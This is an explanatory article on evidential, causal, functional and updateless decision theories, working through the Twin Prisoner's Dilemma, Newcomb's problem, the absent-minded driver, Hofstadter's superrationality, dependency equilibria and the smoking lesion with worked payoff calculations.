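# Choosing as if for every similar agent: evidential, functional and updateless decision theories

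## Two copies facing one choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things the agent does not know. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option, then adding the results. The phrase "if the agent takes that option" causes no trouble in most decisions, but it does when other agents reason the way the chooser does, because the chooser's decision is then correlated with theirs even where it has no effect on them. According to some theories, an agent in this position should choose as though it were settling what all the similar agents do. Many philosophers instead hold the causal view, that an agent should count only what its own act brings about.

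The standard test case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to puzzles that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the name and the story about prison sentences to Albert Tucker. In the twin version the two players are copies of one agent. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and play only once. Each must either cooperate or defect, each wants only a high payoff for itself, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as it does. The payoffs are these, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

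| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the table are utilities, so they already reflect everything the agent cares about. An agent that felt bad about exploiting its twin would have different numbers.

### Dominance and symmetry

One argument for defecting compares the payoffs column by column. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the twin defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both columns, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the twin will do. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, calls the rule behind this argument the dominance principle, under which a choice is rational if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever else happens. But the twin can reason the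 same way, and then both defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating.

According to the symmetry argument, the twin will reach whatever conclusion the agent reaches, since both go through the same reasoning. One therefore cannot cooperate while the other defects, and as Collins puts it, four possibilities shrink to two. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it should cooperate. Collins describes a version that relies only on both players being rational. Copies don't need to be rational for the argument to work, because two copies with the same bad habits of thought would also reach the same conclusion.

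Both arguments get the arithmetic right, but they compare different cells. Dominance holds the twin's choice fixed and compares cells within a column, while symmetry compares cells on the diagonal, where the twin's choice changes with the agent's. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the disagreement to a belief. Bonanno counts a choice as rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. A player who believes "if I cooperate the other will cooperate, and if I defect the other will defect" is therefore rational to cooperate, so a critic has to find fault with the belief itself. Critics usually object that the belief gives the player an influence over the twin that the set-up rules out, but it could just describe what the player would conclude about the twin if it supposed its own choice were different.

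### Evidence and influence

An *act* is what the agent does on one occasion, here cooperating or defecting. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might receive. In the twin case the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its policies are just its acts. If it first saw a lamp that could glow red or green, it would have four policies, one of which is "cooperate on red, defect on green". A *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it observes anything.

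The *conditional probability* of a state S given an act A is

$$P(S \mid A) = \frac{P(S \,\&\, A)}{P(A)},$$

which makes sense only if P(A) is above zero. It measures how likely S is on the supposition that A is true. *Causal influence* is something else: A influences S if reaching in and changing A would change S, or change how likely S is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* separates the two with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, because it suggests that the coin favours heads. The first toss does nothing to the second.

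The two main theories differ over which of these belongs in the expected-utility sum. Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) directs it to the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. With U for utility and E for expectation, the rules are:

$$\text{EDT: choose the } a \text{ that maximises } E[U \mid a]$$

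$$\text{CDT: choose the } a \text{ that maximises } E[U \mid do(a)]$$

The symbol *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the operation as setting the act to *a*, following the arrows of causation outwards to recompute everything the act affects, and leaving the rest unchanged. The act is then no longer evidence about its own causes. Supposing that one has cooperated would normally suggest something about the kind of reasoner one is, and so about one's twin, but *do(cooperate)* doesn't support that inference.

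For the twin case, let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. An agent following CDT uses the same p for both of its options, since neither option affects the twin:

- cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Defecting comes out ahead by exactly 1 whatever p is. This is the dominance argument again, now as a calculation.

An agent following EDT lets the probability move with the act. Let m be the probability that the twin's choice matches the agent's, and suppose m is the same for both acts:

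- cooperating is worth 2m + 0(1 − m) = 2m
- defecting is worth 1m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m

For a perfect copy, m is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates. With a 99% chance of a match, the values are 1.98 and 1.02. They are equal at m = 3/4, and below that an agent following EDT defects as well.

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning, which favors an option that is better in every column of a decision table, sometimes fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is wasted effort if the student is going to pass, and also if the student is going to fail, so it seems better not to study. This reasoning is mistaken because studying changes the chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states heading the columns to be independent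 of the acts. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what kind of independence this must be. The twin's choice is causally independent of the agent's, so for a causal theorist dominance applies. But the two choices are not probabilistically independent, so for an evidential theorist an agent who relies on dominance here is repeating the student's mistake.

### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict arises when only one person is choosing, in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the guess.

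| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. An agent following CDT therefore takes both, since its choice cannot change what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If dollars are treated as utilities, an agent following EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes only one box.

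Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, which explains the resemblance to the twin case. He retells the dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand alone. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends instead on a prediction. Lewis argues that the prediction need not come before the choice and that nobody has to believe it, provided that some process that could serve as a prediction takes place and the agent can't affect its result. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks like the agent is such a replica.

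If Lewis is right, anyone who one-boxes with a reliable predictor but defects against a twin needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ in significant ways.

### Three meanings of "as if"

Nobody in this dispute needs to hold that the agent literally causes its twin to cooperate. Leslie (1991) thinks that an agent can make certain what an exact double does, and coined the term "quasi-causing" to mark that this is not true causation. On Leslie's account, an agent can throw a stone in its own half of a suitably duplicated universe and so ensure that a bird dies in the other half. That leaves open what the agent is doing when it chooses "as if" for both. There are at least three answers, and one can accept one without the others.

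**My choice is evidence about yours.** On this reading, the agent accepts that it controls only itself. It chooses *as if* it controlled the twin only in the sense that its calculations give the same result, because it assigns the twin's cooperation a high probability when it considers cooperating and a low one when it considers defecting. Superrationality, the idea that players who reason equally well should expect to reach the same answer and choose accordingly, can rest on this claim. The same reasoning also applies to many cases without copies. If a medical condition inclines people to some behaviour, for example, the behaviour is evidence of the condition even though the condition doesn't decide anything.

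**The two choices are one mathematical fact.** Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its twin to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both show 7336 unless one malfunctions, because the sum has only one correct answer. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. On this view, the agent chooses *as if* it were fixing the answer to a calculation that both players are doing, so when it imagines choosing differently, it imagines its twin choosing differently too.

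This second claim does not extend to a medical condition, as the first does, because a medical condition does not compute anyone's decision. But it does cover some cases that the first does not. Suppose the agent learns, before choosing, that its twin has cooperated. Its own choice is then no longer evidence about the twin's, but the two choices may still be outputs of the same computation. The second claim also requires an awkward kind of supposition. A calculation has only one correct answer, so an agent that imagines it coming out differently is supposing something mathematically impossible for at least one of its options.

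**I should follow the policy I would have chosen for us all beforehand.** This claim is about the standpoint from which to choose, while the other two describe a link between the players. The agent acts as if it had not yet observed anything and were writing a single rule for every copy to follow, guided by its prior. In the plain twin case, it would choose "everyone cooperates", which gives each copy 2, over "everyone defects", which gives each copy 1.

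The difference appears when the copies see different things. Suppose a fair coin sends one copy to a red room and the other to a green room. The copy in the red room can give up 1 unit so that the copy in the green room gains 10. The copy in the green room has no choice to make, and each copy still wants only its own gain. Before the toss, each copy expects to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 from a rule of giving up the unit in the red room. After the toss, the copy in the red room can only lose by following that rule. Giving up the unit is not evidence of any benefit to itself, and its similarity to the other copy doesn't help it either, as long as it takes the room's colour into account. Only the third claim gives it a reason to give up the unit.

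However, choosing a policy does not produce cooperation between twins without a further assumption. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point with diagrams in which an agent's decision rule and its act are separate variables. In a diagram of physical causes, the agent's policy does not affect the twin's policy, just as the agent's act does not affect the twin's act. An agent that picks the best policy for itself, judging policies by their physical effects, will therefore defect. To cooperate, it must also treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, which is the second claim, or have some other reason to suppose that it is choosing for both.

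## The causal view that the copy's choice is already settled

A causal theorist does not accept the further assumption that would make the twins cooperate. The agent can't affect the twin's choice, so for the agent that choice is a fixed fact. Lewis calls defecting "ratting" and thinks it is rational however alike the two players are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike. A player gains a thousand dollars by defecting, and would be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted".

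This position doesn't deny the correlation. Lewis agrees that players who cooperate with like-minded partners can justifiably expect cooperation in return. He just doesn't think that this gives them a reason to cooperate. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor decided on Friday whether to pay the million into the agent's bank account, and refusing the extra $1,000 on Monday can't change that. (Barnett thinks that refusing is rational all the same, and proposes to amend CDT accordingly.)

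Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box but may not speak, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) uses the same device. The agent knows the friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever the friend sees. A friend watching the twin through a window would likewise want the agent to defect, whichever choice the twin was making. Arif Ahmed, an evidential theorist whom Neal quotes, replies to a closely related argument, in which a genetic test could reveal what is in the box. Before the test, the agent's act is a sign of what the box contains, but afterwards it no longer is. Ahmed holds that these are two different problems, so different acts can be rational in them.

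The two sides disagree even when the players are not much alike. Lewis averages the probability that the partner defects if the agent defects and the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, evidential reasoning favours cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. In the twin table above, defecting gains 1 and the twin's cooperation is worth 2, so r is 1/2 and the formula gives the 3/4 found earlier. Lewis concludes that nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter, since ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas are common and many of them will pass such a low threshold.

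### "Suppose everybody behaved like that?"

The game theorist Ken Binmore has called the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he traces the mistake to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: suppose everybody behaved like that? His silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds the same error in Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. Applied to the twins, the objection is that the symmetry argument compares "both cooperate" with "both defect", although each player can choose only its own act.

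Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about regret. Two players who have both defected would have done better if both had cooperated, and either would have done better still by defecting while the other cooperated. Neither player could bring about either outcome, so Schwarz considers both irrelevant to what a player should do.

Binmore allows that what everybody is doing can be an excellent reason to do the same. If everyone else drives on the left, for instance, I should too. But this reason depends on what the others actually do, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

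Binmore's retort works better for the child than for the twin, because one child's naughtiness is weak evidence of how other children behave, while a copy's choice is almost sure to match the agent's. An evidential theorist can agree that the agent is only itself and still ask what it should expect its twin to do if it cooperates. Calling this reasoning a fallacy assumes that only causal consequences count, which is the point in dispute.

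A causal theorist can also suggest why the symmetry argument appeals to people. Daley and Sadowski (2017) built an economic model of "magical thinking", in which players behave as if choosing an action made their opponents more likely to choose it too. They also gave axioms about behaviour that are equivalent to equilibrium play in the model. The model describes how people may play, so it is compatible with either view of how they should play.

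### Predictors that work from statistics

Neal thinks Newcomb's problem has misled people because they leave the predictor mysterious. He therefore describes predictors that someone could build today. In one story, a town has been settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor has records of how earlier participants chose, and perhaps the church membership lists, the library's lending records or everyone's bowling scores. It is right 80% of the time.

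A participant who reaches for both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, but Neal argues that this is no reason to leave the $1,000. Some mixture of upbringing, genes and books has influenced both this participant and the earlier ones. If the participant knew exactly how, taking both boxes would clearly be right, whatever the mixture was, so it must also be right for a participant who doesn't know. Neal compares this to a disease whose cause also inclines people to smoke. Giving up smoking does nothing to prevent the disease in someone who has the cause.

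He then removes the individual prediction altogether. In his "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates the share q of a population that would take one box, and treats everyone in the population alike. All of them find the million in the opaque box if q is above one half, and none do otherwise. Participants know only that q is either R or 1 − R, for some announced R such as 0.8. Suppose a participant starts out thinking the two equally likely and regards itself as typical. Taking one box is then evidence that one-boxers are the majority:

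$$P(q = R \mid \text{one box}) = \frac{0.5R}{0.5R + 0.5(1-R)} = R$$

With R at 0.8, an agent following EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Each agent takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority does, so one-boxers expect to get the million and two-boxers expect to miss it. But within any one population, either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

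Neal's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer, and each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Just before the money goes out, a rule change lets each of them replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. As with the twins, they can't communicate and each wants only her own gain. Suppose that Alice's cooperating would raise her probability that Sue cooperates by δ, and that her defecting would lower it by δ. For an agent following EDT, cooperating is then better by

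$$2\delta \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \$1{,}000,$$

which is positive once δ exceeds 0.0005. Neal works out how little similarity this takes. If Alice's knowledge of people like herself amounts to having watched fewer than about 1,000 of them, half cooperating and half defecting, her own choice is still enough evidence to tip the balance.

Neal thinks Alice should defect. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 worse off on average than those who defect. Cooperators could do better on average if there were several populations with different rates of cooperation and each embezzler were paired with someone from her own. But Alice can't choose her population, so Neal doesn't count this as a reason to cooperate. He attributes the remaining discomfort to a moral intuition that conflicts with the assumption that Alice cares nothing for Sue.

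The comparison of average payoffs doesn't apply to exact copies, because a copy that cooperates always meets another cooperator rather than a random member of the population. The causal case for defecting against a copy therefore has to rest on Lewis's argument that neither player can affect what the other does.

Neal treats voting as an even closer match to the impersonal problem. Suppose a referendum passes if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. A selfish supporter who sees her own choice as typical can take her decision to vote as evidence that the referendum will pass, so voting may be the right choice under EDT. A causal theorist will tell her to stay at home unless voting is almost no trouble, since one vote has a negligible chance of changing the outcome.

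He adds a case meant to count against EDT. A conscientious liberal voter knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She believes that her decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else. By voting she would learn that her opponents are probably voting too, so under EDT she should not vote, even if voting is no burden to her. An evidential theorist could accept this conclusion, or doubt that her choice would be evidence about that group alone.

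Causal reasoning can support voting. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who showed that voting can be worthwhile for people who care about others. The chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit grows in proportion, so the expected benefit need not vanish. Such a voter cooperates because she cares about other people, not because her choice is correlated with other voters' choices.

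### When the agent may be the simulation

A causal theorist can also reach a cooperative choice without including any correlation in the expected-utility calculation if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Neal doubts that any other method of prediction could be right nearly every time, since a decision may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. If the simulation is detailed enough, the agent can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated agent's choice causes the prediction, which determines what goes into the real opaque box.

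Suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is real, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000, whatever the box contains. If it is simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the box for the real participant, whatever that participant then does. By CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

$$\tfrac12 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$1{,}000 = \$499{,}500.$$

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the sum. With these payoffs, any probability of being simulated above 1 in 1,001 is enough, so the probability doesn't have to be as high as 1/2.

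The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. The simulation never receives any money, and presumably ends soon after it chooses. If it cared only about its own fate, its choice as a simulation would make no difference to anything it valued. The agent should then decide as though it were real, and by CDT it would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's, and he doubts that it is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future. But many people care about their future selves without feeling the same about a duplicate, and the argument fails for agents with such *indexical* values, which refer to "me".

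Neal also assumes that a detailed simulation would have experiences like the real participant's. If the simulation had none, an agent with experiences could conclude that it was real, and would take both boxes.

The assumption about caring matters even more for the twins. In the original dilemma, each twin wants a high payoff for itself. Not knowing which twin it is makes no difference, because defecting gains 1 for either. Suppose instead that the agent wants the *left-hand* twin to do well, whichever twin it turns out to be, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is the left-hand twin, cooperating lowers that twin's payoff by 1. If it is the right-hand twin, cooperating raises the left-hand twin's payoff by 2. An agent following CDT therefore cooperates, because cooperating is better by ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. This result needs both uncertainty about which twin the agent is and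 a goal that stays the same either way.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If every instance of the agent takes one box with the same probability, the best probability is about 0.99983, and the expected payoff is eight cents more than a million dollars. Neal thinks this refutes the idea that all the instances are one person who must make a single choice. However, an agent choosing one policy for all the instances would pick the same probability, so the example doesn't count against choosing for all of them at once.

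### The absent-minded driver

Two moments in one life can be related in much the same way as two copies. In a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver will pass two motorway exits that look identical, and on reaching one cannot remember whether there was another before it. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, a plan can only be a single probability p of continuing, used at each exit. Its expected value is

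$$0(1-p) + 4p(1-p) + 1p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Would a driver following CDT stick to this plan on arriving at an exit? Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Dividing belief in proportion to these expected visits gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of being at the first exit and 2/5 of being at the second. Causal reasoning then holds fixed what the driver does at the other exit:

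- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The 2 is the value of going on from the first exit to the second and following the plan there, which is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1.

The two are equal, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. No other plan is stable in this way. A driver who always left would be certain that this was the first exit, and would want to continue. If the plan were always to continue, the driver would think both exits equally likely and would want to leave.

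The result depends on how the driver divides belief between the exits. An alternative rule assigns probabilities to whole journeys, then splits each journey's probability evenly among the exits on it. When p is 2/3, this rule gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so the driver would deviate from the best plan.

### How far this method reaches

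In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how widely such reasoning applies. They look for *self-locating beliefs* (beliefs about which instance of oneself one is) that would let a CDT agent keep to the ex ante best policy, the one with the highest expected utility before any observation. A policy passes their test if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate at any single point. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that the ex ante best policy always passes under Generalised Thirding, the rule that gave 3/5 above, when the only other instances are exact copies.

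Most predictors and lookalikes are not exact copies, so Cooper and colleagues let another agent's behaviour be any function of the agent's policy. For some functions, they can construct an equivalent problem that contains only copies. For example, a predictor with 75% accuracy behaves just like one that tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The construction works if the other agent's behaviour could result from sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and reacting to the samples. The ex ante best policy then passes the test. If the function is merely continuous, with no sudden jumps, they can replace it with increasingly good approximations. If it is also differentiable, with a definite rate of change everywhere, they need no explicit simulations. Instead, the more sharply the other party's behaviour responds to the agent's policy, the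 more weight the agent gives to being that party.

Passing the test is a weaker condition than being the policy CDT selects, as one of their examples shows. Dorothea is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora must decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. In one version, Theodora behaves each time as if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea then assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations, and even as a simulation she wants the real Dorothea to do well.

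Three policies pass: always defecting, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best policy available to Dorothea, worth about 2.19 to her in advance, while cooperating with probability about 0.36 is the worst, worth about 1.68. The modified beliefs allow her to do what she would have planned, but something else has to steer her away from the other two policies.

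Cooper and colleagues also prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs let the best policy pass in some problems where another agent's behaviour jumps when the deciding agent's policy changes by an arbitrarily small amount. A predictor's behaviour jumps in this way if it fills the box only for agents completely certain to take one box. To have reasonable beliefs, the deciding agent must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, expect its act to make that copy's matching act likelier, and give no probability to being in a situation that could not arise under its policy. The results also require the other agents to randomise independently each time they act.

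A more basic difficulty arises when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. The theorems can still apply, because the function may represent only what the agent's policy is evidence for. Cooper and colleagues accordingly define the best policy evidentially, and they acknowledge that a causal planner may rank policies differently. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, an agent that follows CDT and makes its plans at any later time will plan to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even without a literal simulation, on the grounds that anything that behaves exactly as the agent does deserves to count as a copy. This is somewhat plausible for a predictor with a detailed model of the agent's reasoning, but much less so for Neal's predictor, which uses church lists and bowling scores. A participant in that town has no reason to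 think it might be an entry in the records, so by CDT it should take both boxes.

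## The evidential view that a choice is evidence about similar agents

An evidential theorist only needs a participant's choice in Neal's town to make one prediction more likely than the other, and doesn't have to ask whether the participant might be an entry in the predictor's records. The same reasoning applies to cooperation. As long as an agent's choice is evidence about the other player's, the agent doesn't have to be a copy of that player or wonder which of the two it is.

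### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The best-known early argument of this kind is in the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), which reprints a *Scientific American* column from June 1983. Hofstadter had asked twenty friends by letter to choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told each of them to consult no one and to aim only to get as much money as possible.

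Hofstadter hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He reasoned that all rational thinkers must accept a valid argument, just as any two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will get 39. If reasoning alone determines what to do, all twenty must make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are all C and all D. A player who sees this will cooperate, preferring the $57 from all C to the $19 from all D. The argument works only if the players are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter calls such reasoners *superrational*.

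He denies that this involves any strange causation. Suppose the other pupils' answers to the division problem lie in sealed envelopes on your desk, and you notice that your answer, 49, should have been 39. You now expect to find 39 in the envelopes too, but their contents haven't changed. For the same reason, he thinks a player should cooperate even if the others have already moved.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors got $43 each and cooperators $15. The cooperators Hofstadter quotes had not followed his argument either. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and so expected six or seven cooperators, which was about right. Then he defected, because defecting pays more for any fixed number of cooperators.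 Hofstadter complains that Buresh used his own mind to predict everyone else's choice, then treated his final decision as independent of theirs.

The experiment shows that clever people do not all reach the same answer, which matters to anyone playing against them, but it doesn't show what superrational players should do. The argument for superrationality also has a gap. A causal theorist can agree that reasoning leads every player to the same answer and hold that the answer is D. It then doesn't matter which common answer would be better, because only D was ever possible. The evidential view can avoid this problem. A player who does not yet know what it will conclude can treat each possible conclusion as evidence about what similar players will conclude. This requires a probability that they will agree rather than a proof that everyone must.

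Superrational players do not always choose the same act. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If they all make the same choice, nobody wins. The best common rule is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on a particular number, which gives each a chance of winning of just under 2%. Hofstadter says that a player who rolls a different number and gives in to the temptation to send a telegram anyway never really decided to follow the die.

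### How strong the evidence has to be

With the payoffs in the twin table, an agent following EDT cooperates when m, the probability that the other player's choice matches its own, is above 0.75. This assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses. Without that assumption, write P(C | C) for the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and P(C | D) for the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth 2P(C | C) and defecting 1 + 2P(C | D), so an agent following EDT cooperates when

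$$P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D) > \tfrac12.$$

A high chance of meeting a cooperator is therefore not enough to make cooperating the better choice. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.95 when the agent does and 0.5 when it doesn't, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting is worth 2.

Hofstadter's payoffs give a slightly lower threshold, 5/7 or about 0.71, but a friend who only considered himself typical would still fall short of it. Suppose he had no idea what share of the group would cooperate, and thought every share from none to all equally likely. Cooperating himself would raise the share he expected among the others to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. That makes m equal to 2/3, which is below the threshold, so by EDT he should defect. To cooperate, he would need some further reason to expect a match, and finding one for agents that aren't copies is a separate problem.

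### Dependency equilibria

These calculations cover only one player's beliefs. Game theorists usually want beliefs and choices that are consistent across all the players. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose independently, and none can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* allows some dependence between their choices. A mediator draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by departing from it. But a player who considers departing still holds the others' choices fixed, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

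Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, drops that restriction. He starts from a joint probability distribution P over what the two players do, which may contain any correlation at all. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act a that a player takes with positive probability does at least as well as every alternative a′, when the player judges each act by the probabilities conditional on that act:

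$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_b P(b \mid a')\,u(a',b).$$

Here b ranges over the other player's acts and u is the player's utility. The same condition must hold for the other player. Each player therefore maximises expected utility as EDT requires, and both use the same set of beliefs.

Spohn works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the twin table. One family of equilibria has these probabilities, where x can be anything from 0 to 1:

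| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | ½x(1 + x) | ½x(1 − x) |
| **Agent defects** | ½x(1 − x) | ½(1 − x)(2 − x) |

The first row sums to x, so the agent cooperates with probability x. The other player cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the agent does, and x/2 if it doesn't. The difference is ½, the threshold derived above, so both acts are worth 1 + x. When x is ½, the players choose the same act with probability ¾. When x is 1, both are sure to cooperate and each gets 2, the most either can get in any dependency equilibrium of this game.

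At that end of the family nobody ever defects, so a probability conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore treats such a distribution as the limit of others in which every combination has some positive probability. This leaves enough freedom that, as he proves, any pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Each player need only believe that, if it deviated, the other would turn out to be playing the Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation qualifies because each player can take its own defection as a sign that the other is defecting. Mutual defection also qualifies, since every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore be rational for players with suitable beliefs, but the concept gives them no way to tell which beliefs they ought to have.

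Spohn set the idea aside for more than twenty years because it seemed to be causal nonsense, with each choice depending on the other. He later answered that a correlation between two choices may come from a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of the two criminals in the original story. Over a long career of joint crimes, they have had time to shape each other's beliefs and desires, which then cause their choices in separate cells. A causal theorist will reply that a deliberating agent should treat its choice as an intervention, cut off from whatever caused it. Spohn prefers models that include the agent's own state of mind as a variable, so that the model still represents the causes of its choice. He concedes that the players are free to break the link between them, in which case they defect. This weakens his case for old partners, since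 either could break the link alone, whereas exact copies could break it only by both defecting.

*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a variant of dependency equilibria in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies dependency equilibria to cooperation between agents with different aims.

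### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to EDT is that some correlations plainly shouldn't affect a choice. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people likely to smoke. An agent enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether it has the lesion. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to require the agent to give up a harmless pleasure to get better news. Lewis complained that EDT, by favouring good news over good results, "commends the ostrich as rational".

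Evidential theorists usually answer with the *tickle defence*. A lesion has to influence the choice somehow, presumably by producing a craving, and the agent can notice the craving (the "tickle") before it chooses. After that, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it feel the craving, as do 10% of those without it. Suppose also that 80% of people with the craving smoke, as do 20% of people without it, whether or not they have the lesion. In the whole population, 74% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers have the lesion. But among people who feel the craving, 90% of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion, so EDT allows an agent that feels the craving to smoke.

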